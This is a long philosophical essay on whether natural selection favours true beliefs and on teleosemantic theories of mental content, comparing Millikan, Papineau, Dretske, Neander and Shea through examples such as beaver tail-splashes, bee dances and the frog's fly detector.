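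But the calculation is only about what the animal does. An animal with an accurate credence of 0.05 that the food is toxic would also avoid it, if it weighed the harm of being poisoned against the loss of a meal. McKay and Dennett (2009) make this reply to Stich in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, arguing that evolution can make an animal cautious by giving it a policy of keeping away when in doubt, without giving it any false beliefs. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Michael Bratman. We look before crossing a road even when we are almost sure that nothing is coming. We believe only that a car might be coming, and if we had to bet our lives, we would bet that there wasn't one.

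We could tell the two animals apart by making food scarce, so that a missed meal does 5 units of harm. Avoiding the food now does 4.75 units of harm on average and eating it still does 2.5, so an animal with a credence of 0.05 that it is poison should eat. An animal convinced that the food is poison would expect 50 units of harm from eating it and none from leaving it alone, so it would still refuse. So there is some selection pressure for the accurate credence where hunger varies a lot. Selection might still favour the fixed aversion if tracking probabilities took a larger brain that used more energy.

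It is also unclear whether the convinced animal is wrong. Its state may mean *too risky to eat*, which is true of this food, rather than *poisonous*. McKay and Dennett note that perfectly regular errors tend not to last. People who wear lenses that invert or distort what they see blunder about at first, but within a few days they act normally, as if "left" and "right" had swapped meanings. If an animal's brain has always used a signal to steer it away from slightly risky food, it isn't obvious why we should interpret the signal as a false report of poison. We need to know how the state gets its content before we can say whether selection has favoured a falsehood.

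### When selection would favour the false belief itself

McKay and Dennett set three demanding conditions for a false belief that evolution favoured in its own right. It has to help regularly, unlike a mistake about a departure time that happens to make a man miss a plane that then crashes. It has to be a real belief rather than a cautious policy or a gut reaction, such as the trembling of someone on a glass walkway who knows that it is safe. And the benefit has to come from the belief itself, not just from the system that produced it. Most errors of a cautious mind fail this last condition, because they are like a smoke detector's false alarms. We accept some false alarms to avoid missing fires, but they do no good themselves, and we would prefer a detector that caught every fire without them.

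They are not convinced by the cases of delusion, self-deception, religious belief or the false hopes behind the placebo effect. That leaves positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's family or one's future. In one study they cite, 95% of people rated their partner as more intelligent, attractive, warm and funny than the average partner. Such beliefs might keep couples together while their children are young.

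Their evidence about health includes a study of gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, at a time in the late 1980s when few patients lived long. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than men who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and self-reported health. If hope slowed the illness, a more accurate belief would have served these men worse. But the hopeful men may have been healthier in ways nobody measured, and a benefit to patients today is only indirect evidence about what selection favoured in the past.

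McKay and Dennett don't think that being false is what makes such beliefs helpful. A mother who thinks her child is unusually clever may take better care of the child whether or not she is right. Selection would favour a tendency to believe such things without much regard to the evidence, and the beliefs will be false whenever the child is ordinary. This seems to me a bigger problem for the claim that evolved creatures are rational than for the claim that their beliefs are true, since the mother's belief would be poorly supported even if it were correct.

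Even this short list is disputed. Millikan (2010) questions whether positive illusions meet McKay and Dennett's criteria. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also find them a weak example, but hold that useful belief systems depend heavily on false beliefs of other kinds. In their reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) complain that some critics are still too attached to the presumption that false beliefs do harm. But their own exceptions are narrow, and mostly concern matters on which experience is slow to correct us, such as how lovable our children are, rather than physical dangers such as cliffs.

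### Fitness against truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman draws a much more radical conclusion from evolution. *Natural Selection and Veridical Perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman 2010) simulated competition between ways of perceiving, using a simple model in which members of an infinite population meet at random and compete for territories with different amounts of a resource. Some perceived the amounts accurately, while others saw only a few crude categories that matched how useful the territories were. The accurate perceivers could die out, particularly when getting extra information took energy or when too much of the resource was as bad as too little.

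Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned this into a theorem about two strategies. "Truth" estimates the most probable state of the world behind each option, then chooses the option whose estimated state has the highest payoff. "Fitness-only" chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, averaged over all the states that might lie behind it. Across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of different perceptions the creature can have. That is about 0.78 for 10 perceptions and 0.98 for 100.

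The mathematics is sound, but the food example suggests that the theorem has little to do with truth. The food is most probably safe, so the Truth strategy eats it and loses 2.5 units on average, while the Fitness-only strategy avoids it and loses 0.95. Truth does badly because it discards its uncertainty before it acts. An animal that kept accurate probabilities and weighed them by the payoffs would make the same choices as Fitness-only, so it would avoid this food even though its credence that the food is unsafe is only 0.05.

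Hoffman could answer that evolution might build the payoffs into perception, so that the creature never needs to represent anything else. This works best when the payoffs stay the same. Marlene Berke and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, give the example of a stick, which someone may want as firewood at one moment and as a weapon the next. In their simulations, the best-performing perceptual systems represented the world more accurately as the number of independent goals grew.

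The theorem's bound also covers every possible assignment of payoffs, including those with no pattern, and real payoffs may not be typical of these. Both models concern perception, which belief can correct. For example, a straight stick looks bent in water, but few adults believe that it is bent.

### Whether true belief is a condition on having beliefs

Fodor and Lepore argue that even if selection has made our beliefs mostly true, this is an empirical fact about us that might have been otherwise, like the fact that we have two lungs. Dennett needs the stronger claim that nothing could count as having beliefs unless they were mostly true. Fodor and Lepore think evidence about evolution can no more establish that claim than it can refute scepticism. They add that selection doesn't favour every trait of the creatures it favours. Sheep evolved and are stupid, for example, but it doesn't follow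 that selection favoured their stupidity.

Dennett could say that the concept of belief requires beliefs to be mostly true, so mostly false states aren't beliefs. Fodor and Lepore reply by inventing "shmeliefs", which do what beliefs do, feel the same (if they feel like anything) and have the same truth conditions, but which the concept doesn't require to be mostly true. If our states turned out to be mostly false, we would have shmeliefs instead of beliefs, but we would still have thoughts about foxes and the weather, and Dennett would be right only about how to use the word "belief". To rule shmeliefs out, he would have to show that a state can't have truth conditions unless most of the states around it are true.

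An interpretationist could reply that if we took an animal's state to be about foxes, but it occurred near streams and made the animal drink, we would soon decide that it was about water. If states get their content only from interpretation, it is hard to see how an interpreter could ever find a creature whose shmeliefs were mostly false. But if a state gets its content from its causes, or from what selection favoured it for, then its content does not depend on interpretation, and mostly false shmeliefs are at least possible. The objection therefore works only if some theory of this second kind is correct.

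Dennett also argued that we interpret "Mother Nature" when we say what a trait is for, which would make evolutionary function depend on interpretation too. Fodor and Lepore compare this with a fairy tale in which Father Erosion is after the topsoil and a Tree Fairy protects it. They argue that whether preventing erosion is the function of forest cover doesn't depend on our telling such a story.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, still maintains that explaining a trait by what selection favoured is the same kind of explanation as explaining an action by what someone believed, and that both depend on idealisation. But he concedes that selection doesn't guarantee good design, because it can only sort the variants that happen to arise. Snails plagued by a parasite that castrates them, for example, may evolve a defence, or they may die out along with the parasite. Dennett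 adds that no system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to reasons, though some come closer than others.

### What is left of the rule

After these concessions, Dennett can't treat it as a necessary truth, supported by biology, that a system has the beliefs it ought to have. The rule is still a sensible starting point. Selection gives us good reason to expect an animal to be right about things that its senses can detect and its life depends on, if it lives in an environment like its ancestors'. We have less reason to expect accuracy from an animal in a new environment, or from parents judging their own children.

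The rule also works better for credences than for outright beliefs. If we attribute to the cautious eater a credence of 0.05 that its food is toxic, we can explain why it refuses the food now and predict that it will eat when it is hungry enough. We also have to learn a creature's characteristic mistakes by watching it, much as we learn that a particular boy is bad at sums. This approach is close to the soft line, which Dennett had misgivings about.

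One of Stich's objections remains unanswered. He asks whether a frog, when a fly passes, ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue in a certain way will put something tasty in its mouth. Any of these beliefs would be true and would get the frog fed, so we can't work out which one it has by assuming that it believes what it ought to.

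## How a history of selection can give a state its content

Defenders of teleosemantics would settle what Stich's frog believes by asking how states of this kind helped earlier animals in ways that explain why animals still have them. They disagree about which part of that history matters. Some look mainly at what the states led animals to do, and others at what caused the states.

### The beaver's splash

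A beaver that notices danger slaps its tail on the water, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a message like this, passed from a producer to a consumer. The producer and consumer can be whole animals, as they are here, or parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the mechanism that moves its limbs. In both cases natural selection or learning has shaped them to work together, since a tail slap, for example, would do no good if other beavers ignored it.

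Each splash belongs to a family of signals that differ in place and time, and each signal corresponds to danger at the place and time it occurs. A splash further upstream or an hour later corresponds to danger further upstream or an hour later. Millikan calls this kind of correspondence a mapping rule.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we find the right rule by looking at past occasions when the consumers' response helped them survive and breed, and so helped preserve the habit of responding that way. We then ask what correspondence between the signals and the world explains why the response helped. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was something to escape from, so a splash means there is danger.

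Millikan calls the conditions behind these past successes *Normal*, with a capital N to show that they need not be usual. Very few sperm ever meet an egg, but meeting one is a Normal condition for a sperm to do its job. Gravity is likewise a Normal condition for a dive to work, but it would be odd if splashes were about gravity. Some of Millikan's interpreters avoid this result by counting only conditions that the consumer needs when there is a signal but not otherwise.

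### How often a signal has to be right

Suppose that a dive saves a beaver 20 units of fitness when there is danger and costs it 1 unit, in lost feeding time, when there is none. If 3 splashes in 10 come with danger, the average gain from diving at a splash is:

0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 1 = 5.3

Over 100 splashes, a beaver that always dives gains 600 units from the 30 true alarms and loses 70 units on the 70 false ones. Diving has a net benefit as long as more than 1 splash in 21 is a true alarm, so selection could preserve the habit even if nine in ten were false alarms.

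The false alarms contributed nothing to the 600 units. An explanation of why beavers still dive at a splash has to mention danger, but not the falling branches that set off many of the other splashes. The crude causal theory lacks this distinction, which is why it made Joan's state mean *cat or small fox*. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the call for an eagle. Even if clouds and aeroplanes prompted most of these calls, the call would still mean *eagle*, because a monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud.

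The example also bears on Fodor and Lepore's "shmeliefs", which function as beliefs do but may be mostly false. Shmeliefs require a theory on which mostly false states can still have truth conditions, and Millikan's is one, at least for signals. But on her theory, a signal that had never been true could not have acquired its content through selection.

The theory's answer is less intuitive for the cautious eater, which avoids a food that is safe 19 times in 20. Avoiding the food helped the animal's ancestors only when the food was toxic, so the state that causes the avoidance seems to mean *poisonous* and to be false 19 times in 20. Someone who thinks the state means *too risky to eat* could reply that the level of risk explains why the policy as a whole survived. Millikan's answer depends on considering the successful occasions one at a time, and it isn't obvious that this is the only reasonable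 way to explain the animal's behaviour.

The splash calculation also assumes that danger is more likely after a splash than at other moments. If danger were present 3 times in 10 whether or not a beaver had splashed, a beaver would gain just as much by diving at random moments, and selection would not tie diving to splashes. But if danger is present at only 1% of other moments, a dive at one of those moments loses 0.79 units on average. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that teleosemantics should make this kind of link an explicit requirement, so that a state represents a condition only if it carried information about that condition during selection.

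### The honey bee's dance

A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle between its waggling run and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the time it spends waggling corresponds to the distance. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of waggling straight upwards corresponds to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If we assume for simplicity that distance increases in proportion to time, the mapping is:

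- **dance:** a run of *s* seconds, at an angle *θ* to the vertical, in hive *h* at time *t*
- **condition:** nectar 200*s* metres from *h*, at an angle *θ* to the direction of the sun, at time *t*

A run of three seconds at 40 degrees to the right of the vertical therefore means that there is nectar 600 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. If the dancer tilts its run another 10 degrees, the place it represents also moves round by 10 degrees. If the only nectar in that direction is 300 metres away, the dance is false.

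The watching bees are the consumers. Their flights feed the colony and help it to reproduce, but every successful dance has those effects. The presence of nectar 600 metres away in that direction explains why this flight succeeded, as opposed to a flight somewhere else.

Millikan sometimes writes as if the match between bee dances and places were the basic relation of representing, and history were needed only to explain mistakes. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, objects that such matches are too easy to find. Five dances and five distances can be paired in 120 ways. He imagines a simpler dance in which one waggle sends bees 300 metres, two send them 150, three 100, four 75 and five 60. He then scrambles the list, so that one waggle goes with 75 metres, two with 300, and so on. If bees had flown the scrambled distances and found nectar there often enough, the scrambled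 list would have given the dances their content. The way consumers used the signals in the past therefore determines which mapping gives the dances their content, and the mere existence of a mapping does not explain why they have it.

An orderly rule does have the advantage of covering signals that have never been used. In the unscrambled version, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. If the bees' behaviour follows that rule, six waggles would mean 50 metres even if no bee had ever waggled six times. The scrambled list doesn't assign a distance to six. Real bees may never have danced at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical, but a dance at that angle would still have the function of sending other bees 84 degrees from the sun. Millikan calls this a *derived function*, because the new dance gets it from the function of the mechanism that produces dances.

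### Desires first

A honeybee's dance always sends other bees to look for food, but what people do with a belief depends on what they want. Someone who believes that it is raining may take an umbrella or put the house plants outside. David Papineau's theory can account for this because it starts with desires.

Papineau's general formula is close to Millikan's. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B will achieve E. In creatures with desires, the desires are the consumers, and their ends are what would satisfy them.

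A desire is for whatever result led selection to favour it. Selection here includes learning from rewards. Drinking has a series of useful results, from getting water into the body to having descendants, so Papineau picks out the result specific to the desire. He compares the desire to the heart, whose specific job is to pump. If the blood lacks oxygen because the lungs are faulty, the heart has not failed. Likewise, a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if the stomach isn't working.

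A belief's content is roughly the condition under which the actions the belief prompts would satisfy the desires behind them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who wants food goes to look in the fridge. Looking there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so the content of the person's belief is that there is food in the fridge.

This gives a way out of Dennett's circle between beliefs and desires. Papineau can work out from history what a desire is for, without knowing what any belief means, and then use the desire to interpret the belief. This works most clearly for basic desires such as thirst. It is harder to apply to a desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, which nobody's ancestors had, or to a desire for sunny weather, since wanting sunshine cannot produce it. Papineau could say that new desires recombine concepts that gained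 their content in more basic beliefs and desires, but he would still have to show in detail how.

Even a trip to the fridge depends on several beliefs, including one about where the fridge is. Papineau proposes that we first find the condition under which the whole set of beliefs would lead to success, then compare sets that share a belief to see what that belief contributes. But the trip could fail even if all the beliefs were true, because it also depends on facts about gravity and the air that the person may have no beliefs about. It is still unclear how to repair the account.

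A false belief can also be followed by success through luck. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that heads for a stream because it believes the stream contains water. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets to drink, which is the purpose of its thirst, but the belief has not done its job of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream.

Useful illusions look like a more serious problem, because they seem to break the link between truth and biological success. Suppose that people overestimate their own social standing because this keeps them enterprising. The belief then does good precisely when it is false. Papineau replies that a trait can have two functions. Large earlobes, for example, might help with both hearing and cooling. On his view, the function that fixes a belief's content is to help satisfy whatever desires are active. Someone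 who enters a popularity contest to win $100 won't get the money unless they really are popular. This seems a good reply, but it means we must already know which of a belief's functions to use in interpreting it.

### What a state has the function of indicating

Fred Dretske started from what perception provides. He defined a state of type R as *indicating* a condition C if C obtains and, under suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. By this definition, a state cannot indicate a condition that does not obtain. To allow for error, Dretske held that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating.

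A state that indicates something distant also indicates whatever comes between the two. If a rabbit could detect foxes only by their rustling, the state that indicated a fox would also indicate rustling, and selection would seem to have favoured it for both. In 1986 Dretske responded to this problem by requiring learning. If the rabbit can also learn to recognise a fox by its smell, its outline or the alarm calls of birds, there is no fixed list of nearer signs for the state to be about, and what the signs have in common is the fox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers dispute whether this works, and that it seems to deny content to the states of inborn sensory systems. Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

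Learning remained central to his account of how content explains behaviour. An animal sees a light, happens to reach to the right and finds a peanut. After this happens several times, the light makes it reach to the right. Shea explains that the animal got the reward because the light went with a peanut on the right, and that the reward strengthened the link between its response to the light and its reaching. The state that the light causes therefore means that there is a peanut on the right.

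On this account, the firing of some neurons explains why the animal's arm moves now, and what the firing indicated explains why it came to control the arm at all. Dretske called this second kind of cause a *structuring cause*. Few other theories of content make it so clear what mentioning a state's meaning adds to a causal explanation.

But a probability of 1 is a demanding requirement. On this definition, splashes that accompany danger 3 times in 10 have never indicated danger, unless we somehow count the absence of false alarms as a background condition. Millikan's theory requires only that splashes accompanied danger often enough for beavers to benefit. Most signs that wild animals rely on are imperfect, so her requirement looks more realistic.

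### What a sense responds to

Karen Neander also based content on perception, but she relied on causes instead of perfect indicators. In her view, a sensory system has *response functions*. If selection favoured a visual system for going into a certain state, RED, in response to something red, then RED means that something red is present. If an illusion produces RED when nothing red is in view, the system misrepresents.

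Red things produce RED by reflecting light into the eye, so Neander also has to explain why RED isn't about the light. She points out that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to red things, not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski invented a story that separates this theory from Millikan's. The kimu are colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a state B, which red things cause and which they enjoy. Every morning, the kimu with B climb a hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads.

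On Neander's theory, B means *red*, because red things are what the new mechanism responds to. On Millikan's, it means something like *no snorf this way*, because climbing helped the kimu only by taking it away from snorf. Pietroski finds Millikan's reading absurd, because a kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and would join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag among them.

Millikan accepts the consequence. She argues that animals must be able to represent properties that cannot cause their sensory states. A tortoise can't see that a plant is nutritious, for example, but it may still represent the plant as food. Papineau replies that we imagine a richer creature than the story describes. If B only ever makes the kimu climb, it is not so strange to say that B is about safety from snorf. If their visual system also used B to find apples and to avoid blood, redness might well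 be the condition that explained all these successes.

This seems right, and it fits the simulations in which having more independent goals led to more accurate perception. When an animal uses a state for many purposes, the state will tend to have the same meaning under theories based on use and theories based on perception.

Neander also argued from the science of vision. Standard theories hold that the visual system represents surface features, such as colour and movement, before it represents anything that bears more directly on survival. That fits badly with a theory on which an early visual state means only *food* or *safety*. But her own theory has trouble even within perception. Todd Ganson objects that we judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it.

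### Tasks and the information that explains them

Nicholas Shea's theory uses both perception and need, and it does not require a separate consumer. Areas of the brain send signals back and forth, so it may be impossible to find one part that makes representations and another that only uses them. Shea instead begins with the outcomes that a whole system brings about.

A *task function* is an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. It is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of relevant external conditions. A ball that simply shook itself until it reached the bottom of a crater would not qualify, because its shaking doesn't respond to any input. An outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system still does so, in at least one of these ways:

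- it helped the system's ancestors to survive and reproduce
- the system learned from feedback to produce it
- it has helped the individual organism to stay alive

Shea also allows task functions that come from deliberate design, but these depend on what a designer had in mind, so they can't explain where content comes from in the first place.

His example of a stabilised outcome is a mountain chickadee he calls Jayla, which can start from many different places and find food it has hidden. Natural selection favoured this ability in chickadees, finding the food rewarded Jayla's earlier searches, and eating it has kept Jayla alive. Any one of these histories would have been enough to make finding the food a stabilised outcome.

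Shea then asks how a system's internal parts enable it to perform its task. He describes a simple device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. One internal quantity, *r*, varies with the device's position, and another, *t*, varies with the position of the source. The device computes the difference,

*δ* = *t* − *r*,

and sets its speed accordingly. If the source is at 70 centimetres and the device is at 30, *δ* is 40 and the device moves towards the source. By the time it reaches 60, *δ* has fallen to 10, and at 70 it is zero and the device stops.

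The quantity *r* also varies with the activity of the device's sensors and, if the light fades along the workbench, with brightness. These correlations could help explain how the device finds the source, but only if we add that sensor activity and brightness vary with position. Shea takes the content of an internal part to be the information that most directly explains the system's success. So *r* represents the device's position, and *δ* represents its distance from the source.

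For Shea, one thing carries information about another whenever it changes the other's probability, even slightly. In the beaver example, a splash raises the probability of danger from about 0.01 to 0.3, which is far less than Dretske required. Information in this sense is everywhere, so most of it can't be content. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between information that a state merely carries, that would be useful for the animal's goals, that is in a usable format, and that the animal actually uses. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry useful information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs much more processing. A rat's brain might carry easily readable information about the texture of a maze's walls, but that information doesn't help the rat find food. On Shea's theory, carrying information in either of these ways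 isn't enough to give a state content, because the information also has to explain how the animal performs its task.

A system can also exploit a *structural correspondence*, in which relations between its internal parts match relations between things in the world. On a map, for example, the distances between marks match the distances between places. Shea applies the idea to cells in the rat's hippocampus that represent places. Correspondences are as easy to find as mappings for bee dances, so here too a correspondence can give something content only if the system uses it.

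### Perception and need

A rabbit that hears a rustle in the hedge and bolts shows how these theories differ. The last column gives the content each theory would most likely assign to the state that makes the rabbit run.

| Theory | What perception contributes | What need contributes | Meaning of the rabbit's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | In her later work, information that the producer can pick up | The conditions in which the response helped earlier consumers | *danger over there* |
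| Papineau | Little directly | The desires that successful action satisfies | *a threat over there*, if rabbits have a desire for safety |
| Dretske | What the state indicates | The rewards that connect the state to an action | *a fox over there*, if the rabbit has learned several signs of foxes |
| Neander | The causes that selection favoured the sense for responding to | Only the reason why responding was worthwhile | *a rustling over there* |
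| Shea | Information or structure that the animal exploits | The outcomes that selection, learning or survival has stabilised | *a predator over there* |

If the wind made the noise, the rabbit's state is false on four of these theories. It is true on Neander's, because there was a rustling in the hedge. But her theory is about perception, and she could allow that the rabbit heard the rustling correctly and then entered a further state that falsely represented a predator. The theories may therefore compete less than they seem to. Neander's suits the early stages of perception, while Millikan's and Papineau's suit the states that directly guide action.

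### From signals to concepts

Splashes and dances are not much like beliefs. A splash both reports danger and instructs others to dive, but a belief that there is danger may lead to many actions or none. The parts of a dance also don't combine as concepts do. As Shea points out, three waggles in his invented dance mean that there is nectar 100 metres away, whatever the angle of the dance, whereas the words "is tall" are neither true nor false until someone combines them with a name.

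Millikan's derived functions are meant to extend her theory to concepts. The mechanism that colours an octopus's skin has the function of matching the skin to the animal's surroundings. When the octopus settles on a seabed unlike any its ancestors encountered, its new skin pattern has the function of matching that seabed. A learning mechanism can give functions to new states in the same way.

Shea gives the example of a baby, Zeb, who has an inborn mechanism for recognising people by their faces. When Zeb uses it to learn what his father, Abe, looks like, he acquires a state with the function of tracking Abe, although nothing in Zeb's evolutionary past had to do with Abe in particular. Millikan says much the same about concepts of kinds of animal. What a concept refers to depends on what the thinker's learning mechanisms have given it the function of recognising, not on what the thinker believes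 about it. So a child who thinks whales are fish can still think about whales.

Derived functions are less helpful when a learning mechanism has a very general function. Suppose someone hears the song of a loon, a kind of water bird, and learns its pattern. The brain's general mechanism for finding patterns in sound may have no function more specific than finding useful ones, which wouldn't settle whether the new state is for tracking loons, this particular loon or just the sound. Shea argues that feedback can supply a more specific function later. If the listener starts using the song to find loons, and success keeps the habit going, loons help to explain the success. Before that, the state may have no definite content.

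Thoughts about tomorrow, democracy or quarks are harder still to explain. Neander's theory, which she offered only for perception, doesn't apply to thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow cannot cause them. Quarks are everywhere, so it is hard to see how any past success could have depended on their being in one place rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of case the weightiest objection to teleosemantics, but adds that no other naturalistic theory has yet explained such thoughts either. In 2018 Shea set aside beliefs that justify one another or that people offer as reasons, and he later wrote a book about concepts, *Concepts at the Interface* (2024).

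Papineau's theory seems to have the best chance of explaining beliefs like a physicist's beliefs about quarks, because it lets concepts recombine and doesn't require each belief to have helped anyone's ancestors. The physicist's beliefs lead to experiments, and the experiments satisfy a desire to predict the results correctly. But the predictions would be correct as long as the instruments behaved as if there were quarks, which is a weaker condition than quarks existing. To explain why the physicist's beliefs are about quarks themselves, Papineau would have to appeal to a desire for the truth about quarks, and then explain how that desire came to be about quarks.

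## Indeterminate functions and creatures without a history

Critics of teleosemantics find the same kind of uncertainty about content in states much simpler than a physicist's beliefs. Their usual example is a frog like the one Stich asked about, which flicks out its tongue when a fly passes.

### What the frog's signal means

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described the signals that a frog's eye sends to its brain. They said the frog had bug detectors, but reported that a dangled bit of meat, or any other small moving object, would fool it. Philosophers have since argued over whether the signal means *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*. Saying that the meat fools the frog favours *fly*, because a signal that meant *frog food* would be correct about the meat.

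The choice determines which signals are mistakes. Suppose a frog's eye sends 100 signals in a season, each wholesome meal adds 10 units of fitness, and we can ignore the effects of anything else the frog swallows.

| What set off the signal | Number of signals | *Small dark moving thing* | *Fly* | *Frog food* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wholesome fly | 70 | true | true | true |
| A poisonous fly | 10 | true | true | false |
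| A dark scrap of meat on a string | 5 | true | false | true |
| An airgun pellet | 15 | true | false | false |
| Total number of true signals | | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| Average gain from a true signal | | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

If we take the content of the frog's signals to be closer to what the frog needs than to what its eye detects, fewer of the signals are true, but each true one is worth more. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, credits Manolo Martínez with noticing this trade-off. The idea of a selected function alone doesn't determine which content to prefer.

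The three contents also differ in what they imply the frog should have signalled but didn't. Suppose a frog ignores a fly sitting still in front of it. The eye has failed if its job is to signal whenever food is within reach, but it has done what it should if its job is to signal small dark moving things.

### Whether selection can choose

Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle what a frog's fly detector represents. In a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving, a frog that snaps at flies would catch exactly the same meals as one that snaps at small dark moving things, so selection could not favour one over the other. We can describe the detector's function either way, and if the content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics hasn't explained it. Fodor's own theory seems to imply that the content is *small dark moving thing*, because a pale,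 motionless fly wouldn't set off the detector, but a small dark moving thing that wasn't a fly would.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin use Fodor's argument to conclude that selection alone cannot give a state content. In their view, content includes the way in which someone thinks of a thing, as when Kripke's Pierre thinks of one city in two ways, and selection cannot separate two ways of thinking of the same thing. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that teleosemantics has to explain how a state can be true or false, but does not have to explain ways of thinking. This seems a fair answer, but it doesn't settle what the frog's signal means. When a pellet sets off the signal, the signal is false if it means *fly* but true if it means *small dark moving thing*, so the two readings differ in more than how the frog thinks of its target.

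According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), the most common reply to Fodor uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. For example, a toy full of balls might have holes that let only the small ones through. If all the small balls are green, green balls collect at the bottom. This is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small, since colour made no difference to which balls got through.

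This distinction rules out features that make no difference, but every candidate feature in the frog case seems to make one. The fly's being small, dark and moving explains how the frog's eye found it, and its being nutritious explains why catching it helped the frog. Neander compares the frog with antelopes in which selection favours a new form of haemoglobin. The haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, so the antelopes can graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, and so they are healthier and leave more young. Selection favours the haemoglobin for all of these effects. The frog's detector likewise responds to small dark moving things, which helps the frog catch them, which feeds it. This problem remains even if most small dark moving things are inedible, so it doesn't depend on Fodor's unusual pond.

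### Answers from need and from detection

Millikan determines the signal's content by looking at what the tongue-snapping mechanism needs. Snapping helped earlier frogs when it brought them food, so on her account the signal means *frog food*, and the frog in the table makes 25 mistakes. Withrington, in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, points out that Millikan had earlier given the content as an edible bug. Millikan discussed the case again in her 2024 paper "Teleosemantics and the Frogs".

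Neander looks at what the eye can respond to. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so selection cannot have favoured the eye for responding to it. The signal therefore means something like *small dark moving thing*, and none of the 100 signals is a mistake. Mistakes are still possible on her theory. For example, a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs.

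Neander thinks it odd to say that a frog makes a mistake every time it snaps at a pellet, when its visual system is working as it should. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but she attributes this to learning and inference, since a good method of reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion. The frog's response is presumably inborn. It isn't clear how much this argument proves, because the beavers' false alarms needn't have involved any malfunction either, and it still seems natural to call them false.

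Millikan's theory makes it hard to say which conditions belong in a signal's content. A poisonous fly doesn't help a frog, and neither does a wholesome one if a crow is about to eat the frog. Neander makes the same point about male hoverflies, which chase females. Only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs contributed to the next generation, so the male's signal would seem to mean *fertile female that nothing will eat soon*. Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the male's senses could pick up some sign of it, which they can't.

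But Martínez argues that if carrying information requires only a correlation, the male's signal does carry information about fertile females, even though he can't tell them from infertile ones. Suppose that a female is present 60% of the time when his detector fires and 1% of the time when it doesn't, and that 90% of females are fertile. Then the chance that a fertile female is present is 54% when the detector fires and 0.9% when it doesn't.

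Papineau tries to stop sooner by counting only what the snapping mechanism does by itself, which he takes to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the mechanism's function isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects, since no other part of the frog has the job of keeping poisonous ones out. Martínez suggests that the signal is about the natural kind, something like *fly*, that explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being food. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga also uses explanation to settle the content.

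### Asking the scientists

Schulte (2012) complains in *How Frogs See the World* that philosophers often rely on intuition here, and proposes to test theories against what scientists say. He and Neander believe that research on vision favours contents like *small dark moving thing*. But Withrington argues from the same research that frogs and toads recognise prey, because the biologists who studied them described small moving stimuli as the means by which they do so. On this reading, a frog that snaps at dangled meat has made a mistake, as Lettvin and colleagues implied.

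Withrington proposes that a signal's content should satisfy both need and detection. It must be a condition in which the response is beneficial, and also one of the causes that normally produce the signal. Common marmosets, for instance, give a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Insects are an important source of protein for them, so a theory based only on benefit might imply that the call means *protein*. Biologists take it to mean that there are insects to eat, and insects prompt the call.

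This fits the biologists' descriptions better than either theory alone. But it depends on how we describe causes. A fly causes the frog's signal, so we can say that prey causes it. Neander would reply that the fly has this effect only because it is small, dark and moving. The biologists may also have used "prey" without meaning to settle a philosophical question.

Bergman suggests that there may be no fact about which reading is correct. He compares the frog's signal with a vague word such as "bald", which clearly applies to some people and clearly doesn't apply to others. On all three readings, the signal is true of a wholesome fly, and the brain-damaged frog is wrong about the experimenter's hand. The readings disagree only about cases in between, such as the pellet. Bergman argues that philosophers can't agree on what a good theory should predict about the frog because its signal has no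 single content. He thinks human beliefs could still have definite contents because we use them in inference.

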